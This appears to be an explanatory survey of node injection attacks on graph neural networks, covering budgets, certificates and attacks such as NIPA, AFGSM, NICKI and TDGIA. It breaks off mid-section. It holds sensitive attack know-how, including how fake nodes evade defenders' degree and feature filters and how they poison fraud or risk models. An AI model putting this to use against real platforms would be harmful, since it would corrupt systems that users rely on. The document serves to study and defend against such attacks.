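# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks: threat models, degree budgets and the difficulty of certifying against them

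## Graph neural networks, added nodes and the budgets that limit them

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships, papers joined by citations, or products joined when customers buy them together. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, using each node's attributes and the edges around it. Recommender systems and fraud detectors rely on these models. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes with chosen attributes and edges, leaving the original nodes and the edges between them unchanged, so that the model makes mistakes about the original nodes.

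An attacker who could add unlimited nodes could overwhelm any graph, so research on these attacks limits the attacker with budgets. The node budget, ρ, is the maximum number of nodes the attacker may add. The degree budget, τ, is the maximum number of edges each added node may have. Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack within the stated budgets can change a given prediction.

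### From a citation network to a prediction

Most of this research concerns node classification. In a citation network, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's features record which words occur in it. The subjects of a few papers are known, and the model predicts the rest. Cora, a standard test network, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven subjects. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on 20 labelled papers per subject, about 5% of the network. The links make up for the missing labels because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Researchers call this tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or labels homophily.

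The model uses the links through message passing. Each layer computes a new representation for every node by combining the node's current representation with those of its neighbours. These representations are lists of numbers, which start out as the word features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network with k layers gathers information from up to k steps away. The nodes within k steps of a target form its receptive field. After training, no message from outside this field reaches the target.

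The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the usual victim in attack papers. With two layers its formula is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $X$ holds one row of features per node. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so it keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of edges, including the one to itself. The message between two linked nodes with counts $d_i$ and $d_j$ therefore has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Each multiplication by $\hat A$ is one round of message passing. Training sets the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the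 final scores into probabilities.

A graph of three papers is enough to show how an attack succeeds. Papers t, a and b all cite one another. Each has two features, one for biology terms and one for physics terms, and all three papers have the features (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, both weight matrices are the identity, so the two outputs are a biology score and a physics score. Every paper has a count of 3 and every weight is 1/3, so paper t gets scores of (1, 0). The model classifies it as biology with a probability of 73%.

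Now an attacker publishes a fake paper w, which cites only t and has features (0, 4). The count of t rises to 4, and w has a count of 2. In t's new average, t has weight 0.250, a and b have 0.289 each, and w has 0.354. The two rounds go as follows.

| Node | Features (biology, physics) | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | (1, 0) | (0.827, 1.414) | (0.883, 1.061) |
| a and b | (1, 0) | (0.955, 0) | |
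| w (added) | (0, 4) | (0.354, 2) | |

The physics score of t now exceeds its biology score, so the prediction flips. The fake paper has more weight than either genuine neighbour because the normalisation gives more weight to messages from nodes with few edges. The attacker also weakened the genuine links, as the weight between t and a fell from 0.333 to 0.289 only because t gained a neighbour.

The attack also depends on the size of the false features. If w had carried the features (0, 1), in line with the real papers, t would have stayed in biology, with scores of 0.883 for biology and 0.265 for physics. A single fake paper needs a physics value above about 3.3 to flip t. With values held at 1, the attacker needs five fake papers, because four still leave t in biology by 0.755 to 0.687.

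In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2025) derive the general rule for a simpler network that takes a plain average of the neighbours' features. An added neighbour shifts the average by the difference between its features and the old average, divided by one more than the target's original number of neighbours. The average is therefore far easier to shift for a paper with two links than for one with two hundred.

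### What the attacker adds and what stays fixed

The attacked graph has a convenient form as a block matrix, which both Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, use:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\mathrm{new}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

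The old adjacency matrix $A$ sits unchanged in the top left corner. If the graph had n nodes, $B$ has n rows and ρ columns, and it records the edges between old nodes and added ones. $C$ records edges among the added nodes themselves. Some attacks leave $C$ empty, as does *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), on the ground that fake nodes without links to one another are harder to spot. In the three-paper example, with the order t, a, b, w, the matrix is

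$$A' = \left(\begin{array}{ccc|c} 0&1&1&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ \hline 1&0&0&0 \end{array}\right).$$

In an older family of attacks, the attacker instead edits the top left block, deleting genuine edges or adding new ones between existing nodes, or alters the features of existing nodes. Such an attacker needs control over other people's data. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* that on a social network this means breaking into members' accounts or the database, or persuading members to change their own connections. In a citation network, the reference list of a published paper is practically fixed, but a new paper can cite whatever its author likes. Kipf and Welling, like most of their successors, treat citations as undirected edges, which helps the attacker because a fake paper that cites a famous one becomes its neighbour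 even though the famous paper never cited it.

New accounts are also cheap. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, reported that sellers will verify a fake social media account for as little as 8 cents. The figure comes from a University of Cambridge index of prices, tracked over a year, for the text-message codes that platforms require at sign-up. Codes for the United States and Britain cost almost as little as codes for Russia. Codes for Japan and Australia were expensive because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules. The node budget ρ therefore depends partly on the price of accounts, which a platform or government can raise. Edges are also harder to add where the other side has to accept the connection. In some graphs, such as a bank's internal ledger of branches, outsiders can hardly add nodes at all.

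Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that, against an undefended graph neural network with its non-linear steps removed, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge-editing attack with an equal or larger budget. In their proof, each edge that an edge-editing attack would add between nodes u and v is replaced with a new node joined to both. The attacker first sets the new node's features so that it affects u exactly as the edge would have, then adjusts them to do more harm. The comparison favours injection, because one added node with two edges counts the same as one edited edge. The freedom to choose features also has a drawback for the attacker, because it tends to produce nodes that look nothing like their neighbours.

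### The choices that make up a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do and know. For node injection, it consists of several largely independent choices, and two papers may differ on all of them even though both call the attack node injection.

The timing of the attack makes the largest difference. In an evasion attack, the nodes are added after training, when the weights $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are fixed. In a poisoning attack, they are in the graph before training, so the network learns its weights from corrupted data. A poisoning attack can therefore change the prediction for a target node even if the target's receptive field contains no added nodes.

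Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning deserves more attention. Chen and colleagues prefer evasion, because a defender with a clean training graph can compare the altered graph with it. A defender who receives an already poisoned graph has no such reference, and training does not reveal the poisoning. When Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora with entirely random labels, it still reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes. Dai and colleagues answer that in many graph tasks the nodes to classify are present during training, which makes poisoning the more practical attack. The disagreement is largely about deployment, since a platform that retrains every night on all its accounts is open to poisoning, while one that scores new accounts with a fixed model is open to evasion.

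Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the most harmful change directly. Black-box attackers lack the weights, but what they do have varies widely. Zou and colleagues let the attacker see the whole graph and the training labels, and use them to train a surrogate model, a substitute for the real one on which to develop the attack. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) gives the attacker true labels for only a small subset of the test nodes, and the surrogate must be built from those. Ma and colleagues' attacker has no surrogate and queries the real model for its predictions. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* also relies on queries, but limits their number. Success rates are hard to compare across these settings. Certificates are unaffected by these differences, because a proof that covers every altered graph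 holds however much the attacker knows.

The attacker may want to change the prediction for one node or to lower accuracy across many. In 2021, Zou and colleagues designed an evasion attack to minimise the number of correct predictions over a whole set of targets. Dai and colleagues later stated that only poisoning can lower accuracy across many nodes, because evasion leaves the model's weights intact, but the 2021 attack shows that this is too strong. An attacker with many targets does face an extra constraint, because one altered graph, with one set of added nodes, has to work for all of them.

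Limits on features vary just as much. Chen and colleagues require each feature value of an added node to lie between the smallest and largest values in the original graph. Under that rule, the fake physics paper above could not have had a value of 4, and the attacker would have needed five papers instead of one. Zou and colleagues limit the overall size of the feature vector. Ma and colleagues copy the features of real nodes from a class that the attack selects, so that the added nodes blend in. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) allows any features at all, which makes its guarantee harder to obtain but more useful.

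In a poisoning attack, the attacker also chooses whether the added nodes carry labels that the network will train on. Sun and colleagues give their fake nodes fake labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for networks whose users add random noise to their own data before sharing it. There the attacker links the added nodes to the existing nodes with the most neighbours, so that false features and labels mix into those nodes during training. The averaging rule of Ma and colleagues suggests choosing targets with few neighbours instead. The two strategies can both be right, because the prediction for a node with few neighbours is the easiest to change, while bad data spreads best from a node with many.

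### Two ways to limit the edges

Lai, Zhu and colleagues put the two budgets into a single definition. For a graph $G$, the perturbation set B(ρ,τ) contains every graph the attacker could produce:

$$B_{\rho,\tau}(G) = \big\{\, G + (N, F) \;:\; |N| \le \rho \ \text{ and } \deg(w) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } w \in N \,\big\}.$$

Let $N$ be the set of added nodes and $F$ the set of added edges, each of which has at least one end at an added node. $G + (N, F)$ is the original graph $G$ with these nodes and edges added and nothing removed. The added nodes can have any features. The attacker can add at most $ρ$ nodes with at most $τ$ edges each, and therefore at most $ρτ$ edges in all.

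Researchers usually set a degree budget for stealth, since a new account with thousands of connections attracts attention. Lai, Zhu and colleagues observe that many attacks keep each added node at or below the average degree of the clean graph, and that several use one node with a single edge. They report an average degree of 5.68 for Cora-ML, a larger relative of Cora with 2,995 papers, so a fake paper with five edges would look ordinary. Ma and colleagues go further and draw each added node's number of edges from the graph's degree distribution.

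A cap on the total number of edges, which Sun and colleagues used in 2019, permits more attacks than a degree budget that allows the same total. Suppose an attacker may add two nodes to a graph of six. With a degree budget of τ = 3, each added node can link to three of the six, for a total of ρτ = 6 edges. With a total cap of six edges, the attacker can also give all six to one added node and make it a hub. If the attacker uses all six edges to link to existing nodes, the total cap allows 924 wirings, the number of ways to choose 6 of the 12 possible pairs, and only 400 of these respect the degree budget.

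The hub puts all six existing nodes within two steps of one another, so in a two-layer network each can receive messages from the other five. If each added node instead links to three different existing nodes, each existing node gains a route to only two others. In a GCN, however, normalisation dilutes the hub's messages. In a single layer, an added node with six edges sends each neighbour a message about a quarter weaker than an added node with three would. An attacker can compensate with larger feature values, though limits on those values may prevent this.

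Every graph in B(ρ,τ) has at most ρτ added edges, so a proof that covers all attacks under that total cap also covers the degree budget. But such a proof must also cover hubs with more than τ edges, which the degree budget forbids, and it may fail for that reason alone. A proof for B(ρ,τ) does not cover attacks that use these hubs. The product ρτ alone does not specify the degree budget, because ten nodes with five edges each, fifty nodes with one edge each and one node with fifty edges all give a total of fifty.

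### What a certificate proves

A prediction for node v has a certificate at budgets ρ and τ if the model gives v the same label on the original graph and on every graph in B(ρ,τ). The obvious way to establish this would be to try them all. Take the largest connected part of Cora-ML, which Sun and colleagues attacked and which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. An attacker with one added node and five edges can choose its neighbours in

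$$\binom{2810}{5} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{15}$$

ways. A computer that tested a million of these graphs per second would need about 46 years. Ma and colleagues give the general count for r nodes with d edges each as $\binom{|V|}{d}^{r}$, so a second added node squares the number, to about 2 × 10³⁰. Each wiring also allows many different features, or infinitely many if the features are free. The attacker can live with this, because one harmful graph is enough, and Ma and colleagues look for it with an evolutionary search that tries a small population of candidates and recombines the best. A defender who wants a guarantee has to rule out every graph in the set, including the ones that no search would visit.

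The proof must therefore bound the worst case without listing every case. In a toy one-layer model, suppose a node is labelled "genuine" if the average of some feature over its neighbours exceeds 0.5. The feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the node has nine neighbours with an average of 0.8. An added neighbour lowers the average most if its value is 0. Five such neighbours lower the average to 7.2/14, or 0.514, which leaves the label unchanged, but a sixth lowers it to 0.48 and changes the label. This calculation certifies the label for ρ = 5, whatever features the added nodes have and wherever their other edges go.

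In the same toy model, if an added node may carry any value, a single one at −3 pulls the average to 0.42, and no certificate is possible even for ρ = 1. A defence against arbitrary features cannot limit what a message contains, so it has to limit the chance that the message arrives or the number of votes it can change. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) make the worst-case assumption that a single message from an added node is enough to change a prediction. They also note that an added node enlarges the receptive fields of the nodes it connects to, which is one reason proofs built for changes among existing edges do not carry over directly.

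Surviving known attacks is a weaker property than being certified. If accuracy stays at 80% under every published attack, the worst case is 80% or lower, since a better attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. In the slides for *Collective Certified Robustness Against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai plots both as curves over ρ, with accuracy under known attacks above certified accuracy. The true worst case lies somewhere between them. A wide gap can mean that the attacks are poor or that the proof is loose, and it is impossible to tell which from the curves alone.

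Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the given budget. Correctness is required because a certificate only establishes that a prediction stays the same, and a wrong prediction can also be stable. Some papers instead report the certified ratio, the share of a chosen set of target nodes that have a certificate. This ratio needs more careful interpretation, because a model that gave every node the same label would have a certified ratio of 100% at any budget.

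A model that ignores edges and classifies each paper by its own words is also immune to nodes added after training. Zou and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions depend on the edges but not on the order in which the nodes are numbered, then added nodes can change a prediction in at least one graph. A defence can therefore become more robust by using the graph less, but this lowers its clean accuracy, the accuracy when there is no attack.

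## NIPA: fake nodes with fake labels in the training graph

The node injection poisoning attack (NIPA) adds fake nodes to a graph before a model trains on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues, who developed the attack, illustrate the idea in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*, the 2020 conference version of their 2019 paper, with a financial platform that rates its users' risk. An attacker signs up fake accounts and sends friend requests to real members, some of whom accept. When the platform next trains on the graph, false information from the fake accounts distorts the ratings of real users.

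Shortly before NIPA, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) added fake nodes with labels to citation networks in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, choosing one edge and one feature at a time. NIPA instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent, through trial and reward, to choose both the edges and the labels.

### An attack that has to survive retraining

Sun and colleagues write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $N$ be the injected nodes, $F$ their edges and $G'$ the poisoned graph. $T$ is the set of original nodes with known labels, and $U$ is the set without. The attacker solves

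$$\max_{F,\;y_N}\ \sum_{v\in U}\mathbf 1\big[f_{\theta^*}(G')_v\neq y_v\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{v\in T\cup N}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\,y_v\big),\qquad |F|\le\Delta.$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights $θ^*$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ on the genuine and fake labels together. In the outer problem, the attacker picks at most Δ edges $F$ and the fake labels $y_N$ to maximise the trained network's errors on $U$. A poisoning attack is harder to plan than an evasion attack because the attacker has to anticipate this training. A certificate against poisoning has to cover every network that training could produce. Existing certificates delete nodes and edges at random, or split the graph among several networks and combine their predictions by vote.

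The attacker usually doesn't know the true labels of $U$. Sun and colleagues suggest either counting errors on nodes whose labels are public or treating a network's predictions as the true labels.

### Three choices for every edge

NIPA builds the poisoned graph one edge at a time. All the injected nodes are present from the start, with random labels and no edges. The state at each step consists of the current graph and the current labels of the injected nodes. The agent then makes three choices:

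1. It picks an injected node.
2. It picks a partner for that node, which can be an original node or another injected one, and links the two.
3. It sets the label of the injected node from the first step.

The attack stops after Δ edges. On the 2,810-node version of Cora-ML, with 28 injected nodes and seven classes, making the three choices in turn rather than jointly reduces the options at each step from 28 × 2,838 × 7, or about 556,000, to 28 + 2,838 + 7 = 2,873.

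For each choice, a separate neural network scores the options by estimating the total reward that will follow. The scores for the partner and the label both depend on the chosen injected node, but the label scores don't depend on the partner. With this shortcut, the agent can miss a good combination if its first part scores badly.

To compute the reward, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the poisoned graph and counts its errors. The agent receives +1 if the latest step increased the number of errors and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because a single reward at the end would give too little guidance over a long sequence of edges, and the raw error rate changes so little between steps that it would make learning unstable. But the rule is crude. An edge that causes one extra error receives the same reward as one that causes fifty, and an edge that leaves the number of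 errors unchanged receives the same penalty as one that reduces it.

The 2019 preprint by Sun and colleagues describes counting the surrogate's errors on a validation set, while the conference version describes counting them on the labelled training nodes. The results tables are identical, so only one description can match the experiments. The difference could matter because a GCN can fit almost any training labels, as Chen and colleagues showed with random ones, so errors on training nodes might hardly change from one step to the next.

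### How many nodes and edges

Sun and colleagues set the node budget as a share r of the original graph, so ρ = r × |V|. The edge budget is

$$\Delta = r\times|V|\times\overline{d},$$

where $\overline{d}$ is the average degree of the clean graph. On Cora-ML, where the average degree is 5.68, r = 0.01 gives the attacker 28 nodes and about 160 edges. This is 1% more nodes but 2% more edges, because each original edge counts towards the degree of two nodes.

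The formula is meant to give the attacker neither too few edges nor too many. If the attacker had 28 fake papers and only 20 edges to genuine papers, at least eight fake papers would have no edges and therefore no effect, because the experiments discard isolated nodes. With 1,000 edges, each fake paper would have about 36, over six times the average, and a defender could look for the unusually dense group.

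Δ is a total cap, so the agent can still create hubs, and measurements of the poisoned graphs suggest that it may have. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally edges are spread among nodes, rose from 0.397 to 0.463 on Cora-ML at r = 0.10. It also rose on Citeseer, another citation network, but hardly changed on Pubmed, a larger one. A strict degree budget τ might therefore rule out some of the graphs NIPA produced.

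### What the attack achieved in 2019

Sun and colleagues tested NIPA on Citeseer (2,110 nodes), Cora-ML and Pubmed (19,717 nodes). They labeled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, and tested a GCN on the remaining 80%. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five random splits.

| Graph | No attack | r | Random edges | Gradient attack | NIPA with random labels | NIPA |
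|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.3 | 0.01 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| | | 0.10 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Cora-ML | 85.4 | 0.01 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| | | 0.10 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| Pubmed | 85.6 | 0.01 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| | | 0.10 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 69.0 |

The gradient attack first links the injected nodes to high-degree nodes, then adds or removes the edges that most affect the network's loss. NIPA did more damage than either baseline in every case.

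NIPA's relative advantage over random edges was largest when the budget was small. At r = 0.01, random edges caused about a fifth of the damage that NIPA did on each graph. At r = 0.10, they caused about 38% of it on Citeseer, 52% on Pubmed and 63% on Cora-ML. One likely reason random edges did relatively better at the larger budget is that the injected nodes also join the training set. Cora-ML has about 281 genuine training labels under this split, and at r = 0.10 the attacker adds 281 fake ones, so adding 10% more nodes makes half of the training labels fake. At r = 0.01, about 9% are fake.

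Comparing NIPA with its random-label variant shows how much choosing the labels helps the attack. Choosing them lowered accuracy further in all twelve comparisons (four values of r on each graph), but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Results often varied by 2 or 3 points between splits, but all twelve differences were in the same direction, so the benefit is probably real but small. Every attack in the comparison used fake labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the labels do in themselves. A version with unlabelled injected nodes would have shown this.

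Attackers can also corrupt the labels of genuine nodes without adding fake ones. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes such attacks as underexplored and notes that few defences address labels chosen to do harm rather than random mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also state that the injected nodes appear only during training. If they removed these nodes before the network classified the test nodes, all the damage came through the learned weights. Deleting the fake accounts after training would not have helped the platform unless it also retrained the network.

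### More edges per fake node

In a separate test on Citeseer and Cora-ML, Sun and colleagues varied the average degree of the injected nodes from 3 to 10. They stopped at 10 because new hubs would be unusual. Accuracy fell sharply as the degree rose, which they explain by saying that each fake node can influence more nodes. The node budgets are r = 0.01 and 0.02 in the conference version but 0.1 and 0.2 in the preprint's text.

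This is evidence that limiting edges protects the network, but it does not isolate the effect of the degree budget, because the number of injected nodes stayed fixed and the total number of edges rose with the degree. On Cora-ML at r = 0.01, 28 nodes have 84 edges in total at three edges each and 280 at ten each. A better test of degree would compare 28 nodes with ten edges each against 93 nodes with three each, which have almost the same total. Even then, the larger group would add more fake labels to the training data.

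Another test removed up to 90% of the original edges before the attack. NIPA became more effective as the graph became sparser, perhaps because nodes with few genuine neighbours are easier to attack.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The largest of the three graphs has fewer than 20,000 nodes, and the victim was always an undefended GCN. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a large platform that screens new accounts.

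Another weakness is the injected nodes' features, which NIPA does not optimise. It gives each node the average features of the clean graph and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature. Sun and colleagues describe the result as similar to genuine features. But most papers contain few of the words that the features record, so the averages are close to zero. Noise of this size would make nearly half the values negative, and real papers have no negative values. A simple check could catch such nodes, and the noise may account for some of the damage.

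Other researchers have had trouble testing the attack. Sun and colleagues released no code, which is one reason Chen and colleagues left NIPA out of their comparisons in 2022. DeepRobust, an open-source library of attacks and defences for graphs, includes its own implementation, but the developers warn in a copy of the script that runs it, DeepRobust's *test nipa*, that they "haven't reproduced the performance yet". A maintainer also agreed with a user that the example file contained a bug, in an online discussion titled *Issues related to graph injection attacks on NIPA*. The accuracy figures above therefore come only from the original experiments.

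### AFGSM: one target and a linear shortcut

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, objected that reinforcement learning was too slow for large graphs. Their attack, the approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM), targets a single node and has to work after the network retrains. They dropped the fake labels, arguing that attackers can rarely manipulate the training data. Their injected nodes join the graph as unlabelled test nodes, which still pass messages during training.

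AFGSM saves time by simplifying the surrogate. Without the non-linear step, a two-layer GCN becomes $\hat A^2XW$, with a single weight matrix $W$. Wang, Luo and colleagues also assume that one new node hardly changes the degrees of existing nodes. The scores of target t after the attacker adds node w are then approximately

$$Z'_t \approx (\text{terms without } x_w) + c\,x_w W,$$

where $x_w$ holds the features of w, and the number $c$ is positive if w is within two steps of t. The best features follow directly. A word helps the attacker if its weight for the rival class exceeds its weight for the true class. To turn a biology paper into a physics paper, for instance, the fake paper should contain physics terms. The attack samples as many helpful words as an average real paper contains, and avoids pairs of words that never occur together in the original graph. A similar formula scores every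 possible neighbour, and the attacker links w to the best ones.

The usual budget was 10 nodes and 20 edges for one target. The test used 50 targets per graph, all of which a surrogate had classified correctly before the attack. On Citeseer, random injection lowered GCN accuracy on these targets from 89.2% to 77.2%. The attack lowered it to 22.4%, or to 10.4% when the attacker retrained the surrogate after each injection. These drops are much larger than NIPA's, but the attacker used the whole budget on one target at a time.

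AFGSM also ran on a graph of 149,177 Reddit posts. The attacker could use as many edges as the target already had, and half as many nodes. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.2%, even though the attacker chose only the edges and not the features. On smaller graphs, choosing only the edges made the attack much weaker, which suggests that NIPA would have been considerably stronger if it had chosen its features instead of setting them randomly.

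Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted older attacks to node injection in two ways, either adding all the nodes at once under a total cap on edges or adding them one by one, each with its own degree limit. Meta-attack, the strongest of the older methods, did better with the total cap, cutting accuracy on Cora to 18.8%, compared with 24.8% under per-node limits. A simpler gradient method did worse with the total cap, cutting accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 25.6% under per-node limits. They suggest that the extra freedom helps an attack with good information but leads a weaker one to waste edges. If they are right, a degree budget does limit capable attackers, though the order of injection also differed between the two set-ups.

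### The class-specific attack: labels the attacker has to earn

*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) introduces NICKI, an attack on one class of nodes rather than on a single node or the whole graph. NICKI tries to get nodes of the target class classified as members of another, called the base class, for example fraudulent accounts as legitimate ones. The node budget is a share r of the target class instead of the whole graph, and the edge budget is again the number of injected nodes times the average degree. A separate budget limits the features.

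Sharma and colleagues also reject NIPA's assumption about labels. They assume that a human annotator labels the injected nodes, so the attacker has to make them look like members of the base class. The attacker uses a generative model to produce suitable features and adds edges from the injected nodes to real members of that class. The attack then moves the target class and the injected nodes closer together in the network's internal representation, so that the retrained network classifies both as the base class.

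The disguise weakens the attack considerably. On Cora at r = 0.15, accuracy on the target class fell from 81.9% to 39.8% without the disguise, but only to 72.1% with it. On Citeseer the disguised attack barely reduced accuracy, from 74.0% to 73.2%. The undisguised version still assumes that the annotator assigns the base-class label, so its results show what an attacker could do with false labels that nobody checks. DeepRobust's version of NIPA barely worked in the same tests, but given the library's warning, this is weak evidence about the original.

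The disguised attack was far stronger against two defences that cut edges between dissimilar nodes. With one of them, EGNNGuard, accuracy on the target class of Cora fell from 81.6% before the attack to 8.6% at r = 0.10. Sharma and colleagues believe that the injected nodes led the defences to remove genuine edges. An attack that has little effect on a plain GCN can therefore still do serious damage to a defended network.

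Later attacks changed the goal or the limit again. *GANI* (2022) returned to lowering accuracy across the whole graph, with injected nodes that resemble the existing ones. Luo and colleagues (2024) aimed to make predictions less fair between groups while keeping accuracy high. *Reassessing Fairness*, a reproducibility study, confirmed the harm to fairness but only partly supported the claim that the attack outperforms earlier ones. *Devil's Hand* (2025), an attack on networks that train on privately perturbed data, allows only one malicious link to each target. Neither Δ nor τ sets such a limit, so under a degree budget alone, every injected node can link to the same victim.

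## KDD Cup 2020 and TDGIA: 500 added nodes in a graph of 659,574

NIPA and AFGSM attack networks that train on the altered graph. In 2020, one track of the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, instead let attackers add nodes only after training. It drew hundreds of submissions. A year later, Zou and colleagues published the topological defective graph injection attack (TDGIA), which did more than twice as much damage as the best entry.

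### The competition

The graph came from AMiner, an academic search service. *GIAAD*, an archive of the competition's data from the THUDM group at Tsinghua University, lists 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 citation links. Each paper has 100 features, computed from the words of its title, and belongs to one of 18 classes. The organisers released the labels of 609,574 papers, and the attackers tried to get the other 50,000 misclassified. They could see the graph and the released labels, but not the defenders' models. They could add at most 500 nodes with at most 100 edges each, so ρ = 500 and τ = 100.

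The node budget is only 0.08% of the graph, but the degree budget allows each fake paper up to 100 links, more than eleven times the average of 8.7. Together the two budgets allow 50,000 edges, exactly one for each target, and most teams spread their edges evenly.

A fake paper with 100 edges stands out, and most defences deleted nodes with close to that number. THUDM mentions a typical cut-off of 90 edges and a filter that removed nodes with any feature above 0.4 in absolute value. Zou and colleagues therefore stopped at 88 edges per fake paper, which avoided the degree filters but gave up 6,000 of the 50,000 edges allowed. A paper with 88 edges still has ten times the average number. Defenders could have set the cut-off lower, but would probably have deleted more genuine, well-cited papers.

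Zou and colleagues knew about these filters because they worked after the competition, when they had access to the defences, though their attack did not use the defenders' weights. Two of them, Xu Zou and Xinyu Guan, had also helped to prepare the competition's dataset.

### Why added nodes can change a prediction

Zou and colleagues prove that injection can work against any model that uses the edges. Their proof starts with two graphs, G₁ and G₂, that have the same nodes and features but different edges. The model gives some node v a different label in each graph. Such a pair must exist if the edges affect the model's predictions.

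G₁ and G₂ can be joined into a larger graph in which v is the only node they share. An attacker can produce this graph from G₁ by adding the rest of G₂, or from G₂ by adding the rest of G₁. The two results differ only in node numbering, which doesn't affect the model, so the model gives v the same label in both. Since v had different labels in G₁ and G₂, at least one of the two injections changed v's predicted label.

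The construction adds as many nodes as the original graph has besides v. On the competition graph that would be 659,573 nodes, and the competition allowed only 500. The proof therefore doesn't show that an attacker could carry out the attack within that limit. TDGIA is a practical method for finding attacks within a budget.

### Which papers to link to

TDGIA chooses the edges before the fake papers have any features, so it first scores each target by its degree:

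$$\lambda_v=\frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,\tau}}+\frac{k_2}{\deg(v)},\qquad k_1=0.9,\quad k_2=0.1.$$

The first fraction is approximately the weight a GCN gives to a message to v from a fake node with τ edges. The second is the weight in a network that takes a plain average over neighbours, as some versions of GraphSAGE do. The attacker doesn't know which kind the defender uses, so the score combines both fractions. With τ = 88, a target with two edges and one with fifty compare as follows.

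| | 2 edges | 50 edges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN weight | 0.075 | 0.015 | 5 |
| Averaging weight | 0.500 | 0.020 | 25 |
| λ | 0.118 | 0.016 | 7.6 |

In a GCN, the same fake paper therefore has five times as much influence on the first target as on the second, and in an averaging network it has 25 times as much. A paper with fifty genuine neighbours also receives their fifty messages, which dilute the false one.

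These weights are approximate because the formula uses the target's degree before the attack and omits the edge that a GCN adds from each node to itself. With both corrections, the GCN weights are 0.053 and 0.015, and the ratio falls from 5 to 3.6. Zou and colleagues extend the argument from one layer to several by assuming that the attack changes the weights only slightly. That assumption is least accurate for targets with few edges. Regardless of these details, both fractions shrink as the degree grows, so λ always puts the papers with the fewest edges first.

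Research on edge-editing attacks supports this pattern. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) found that nodes with many edges are harder to attack. It also warns that the usual way of choosing test targets includes too few of these nodes, which makes attacks look stronger than they are.

A fake paper's own degree also affects the weight of its messages. Suppose 500 fake papers link only to targets with two edges, and no two share a target. With 22 edges each, they reach 11,000 targets, and each message has a GCN weight of 0.151. With 88 edges each, they reach 44,000 targets, but the weight falls to 0.075. The total weight across all messages doubles, so more edges help the attacker as long as the weaker messages can still change labels.

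In an averaging network, extra edges don't weaken the messages, because the weight depends only on the target's degree. More edges still have a drawback in either kind of network, because one set of features has to mislead all 88 targets, which may belong to different classes.

In the three-paper example at the start, the fake paper had more weight than either genuine neighbour because it had only one edge. A fake paper with 88 edges has less weight than a genuine neighbour with nine. If the target originally had two edges, the genuine neighbour's weight after the attack is 0.158, three times that of the fake paper. The attacker has to make up the difference with stronger features or more fake papers.

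### Batches and features

TDGIA adds the 500 nodes in five batches of 100. Before each batch, it adjusts the scores with a surrogate model, a GCN that the attacker trains on the released labels. The adjusted score is

$$\mu_v=(0.33\,p_v+0.67)\,\lambda_v,$$

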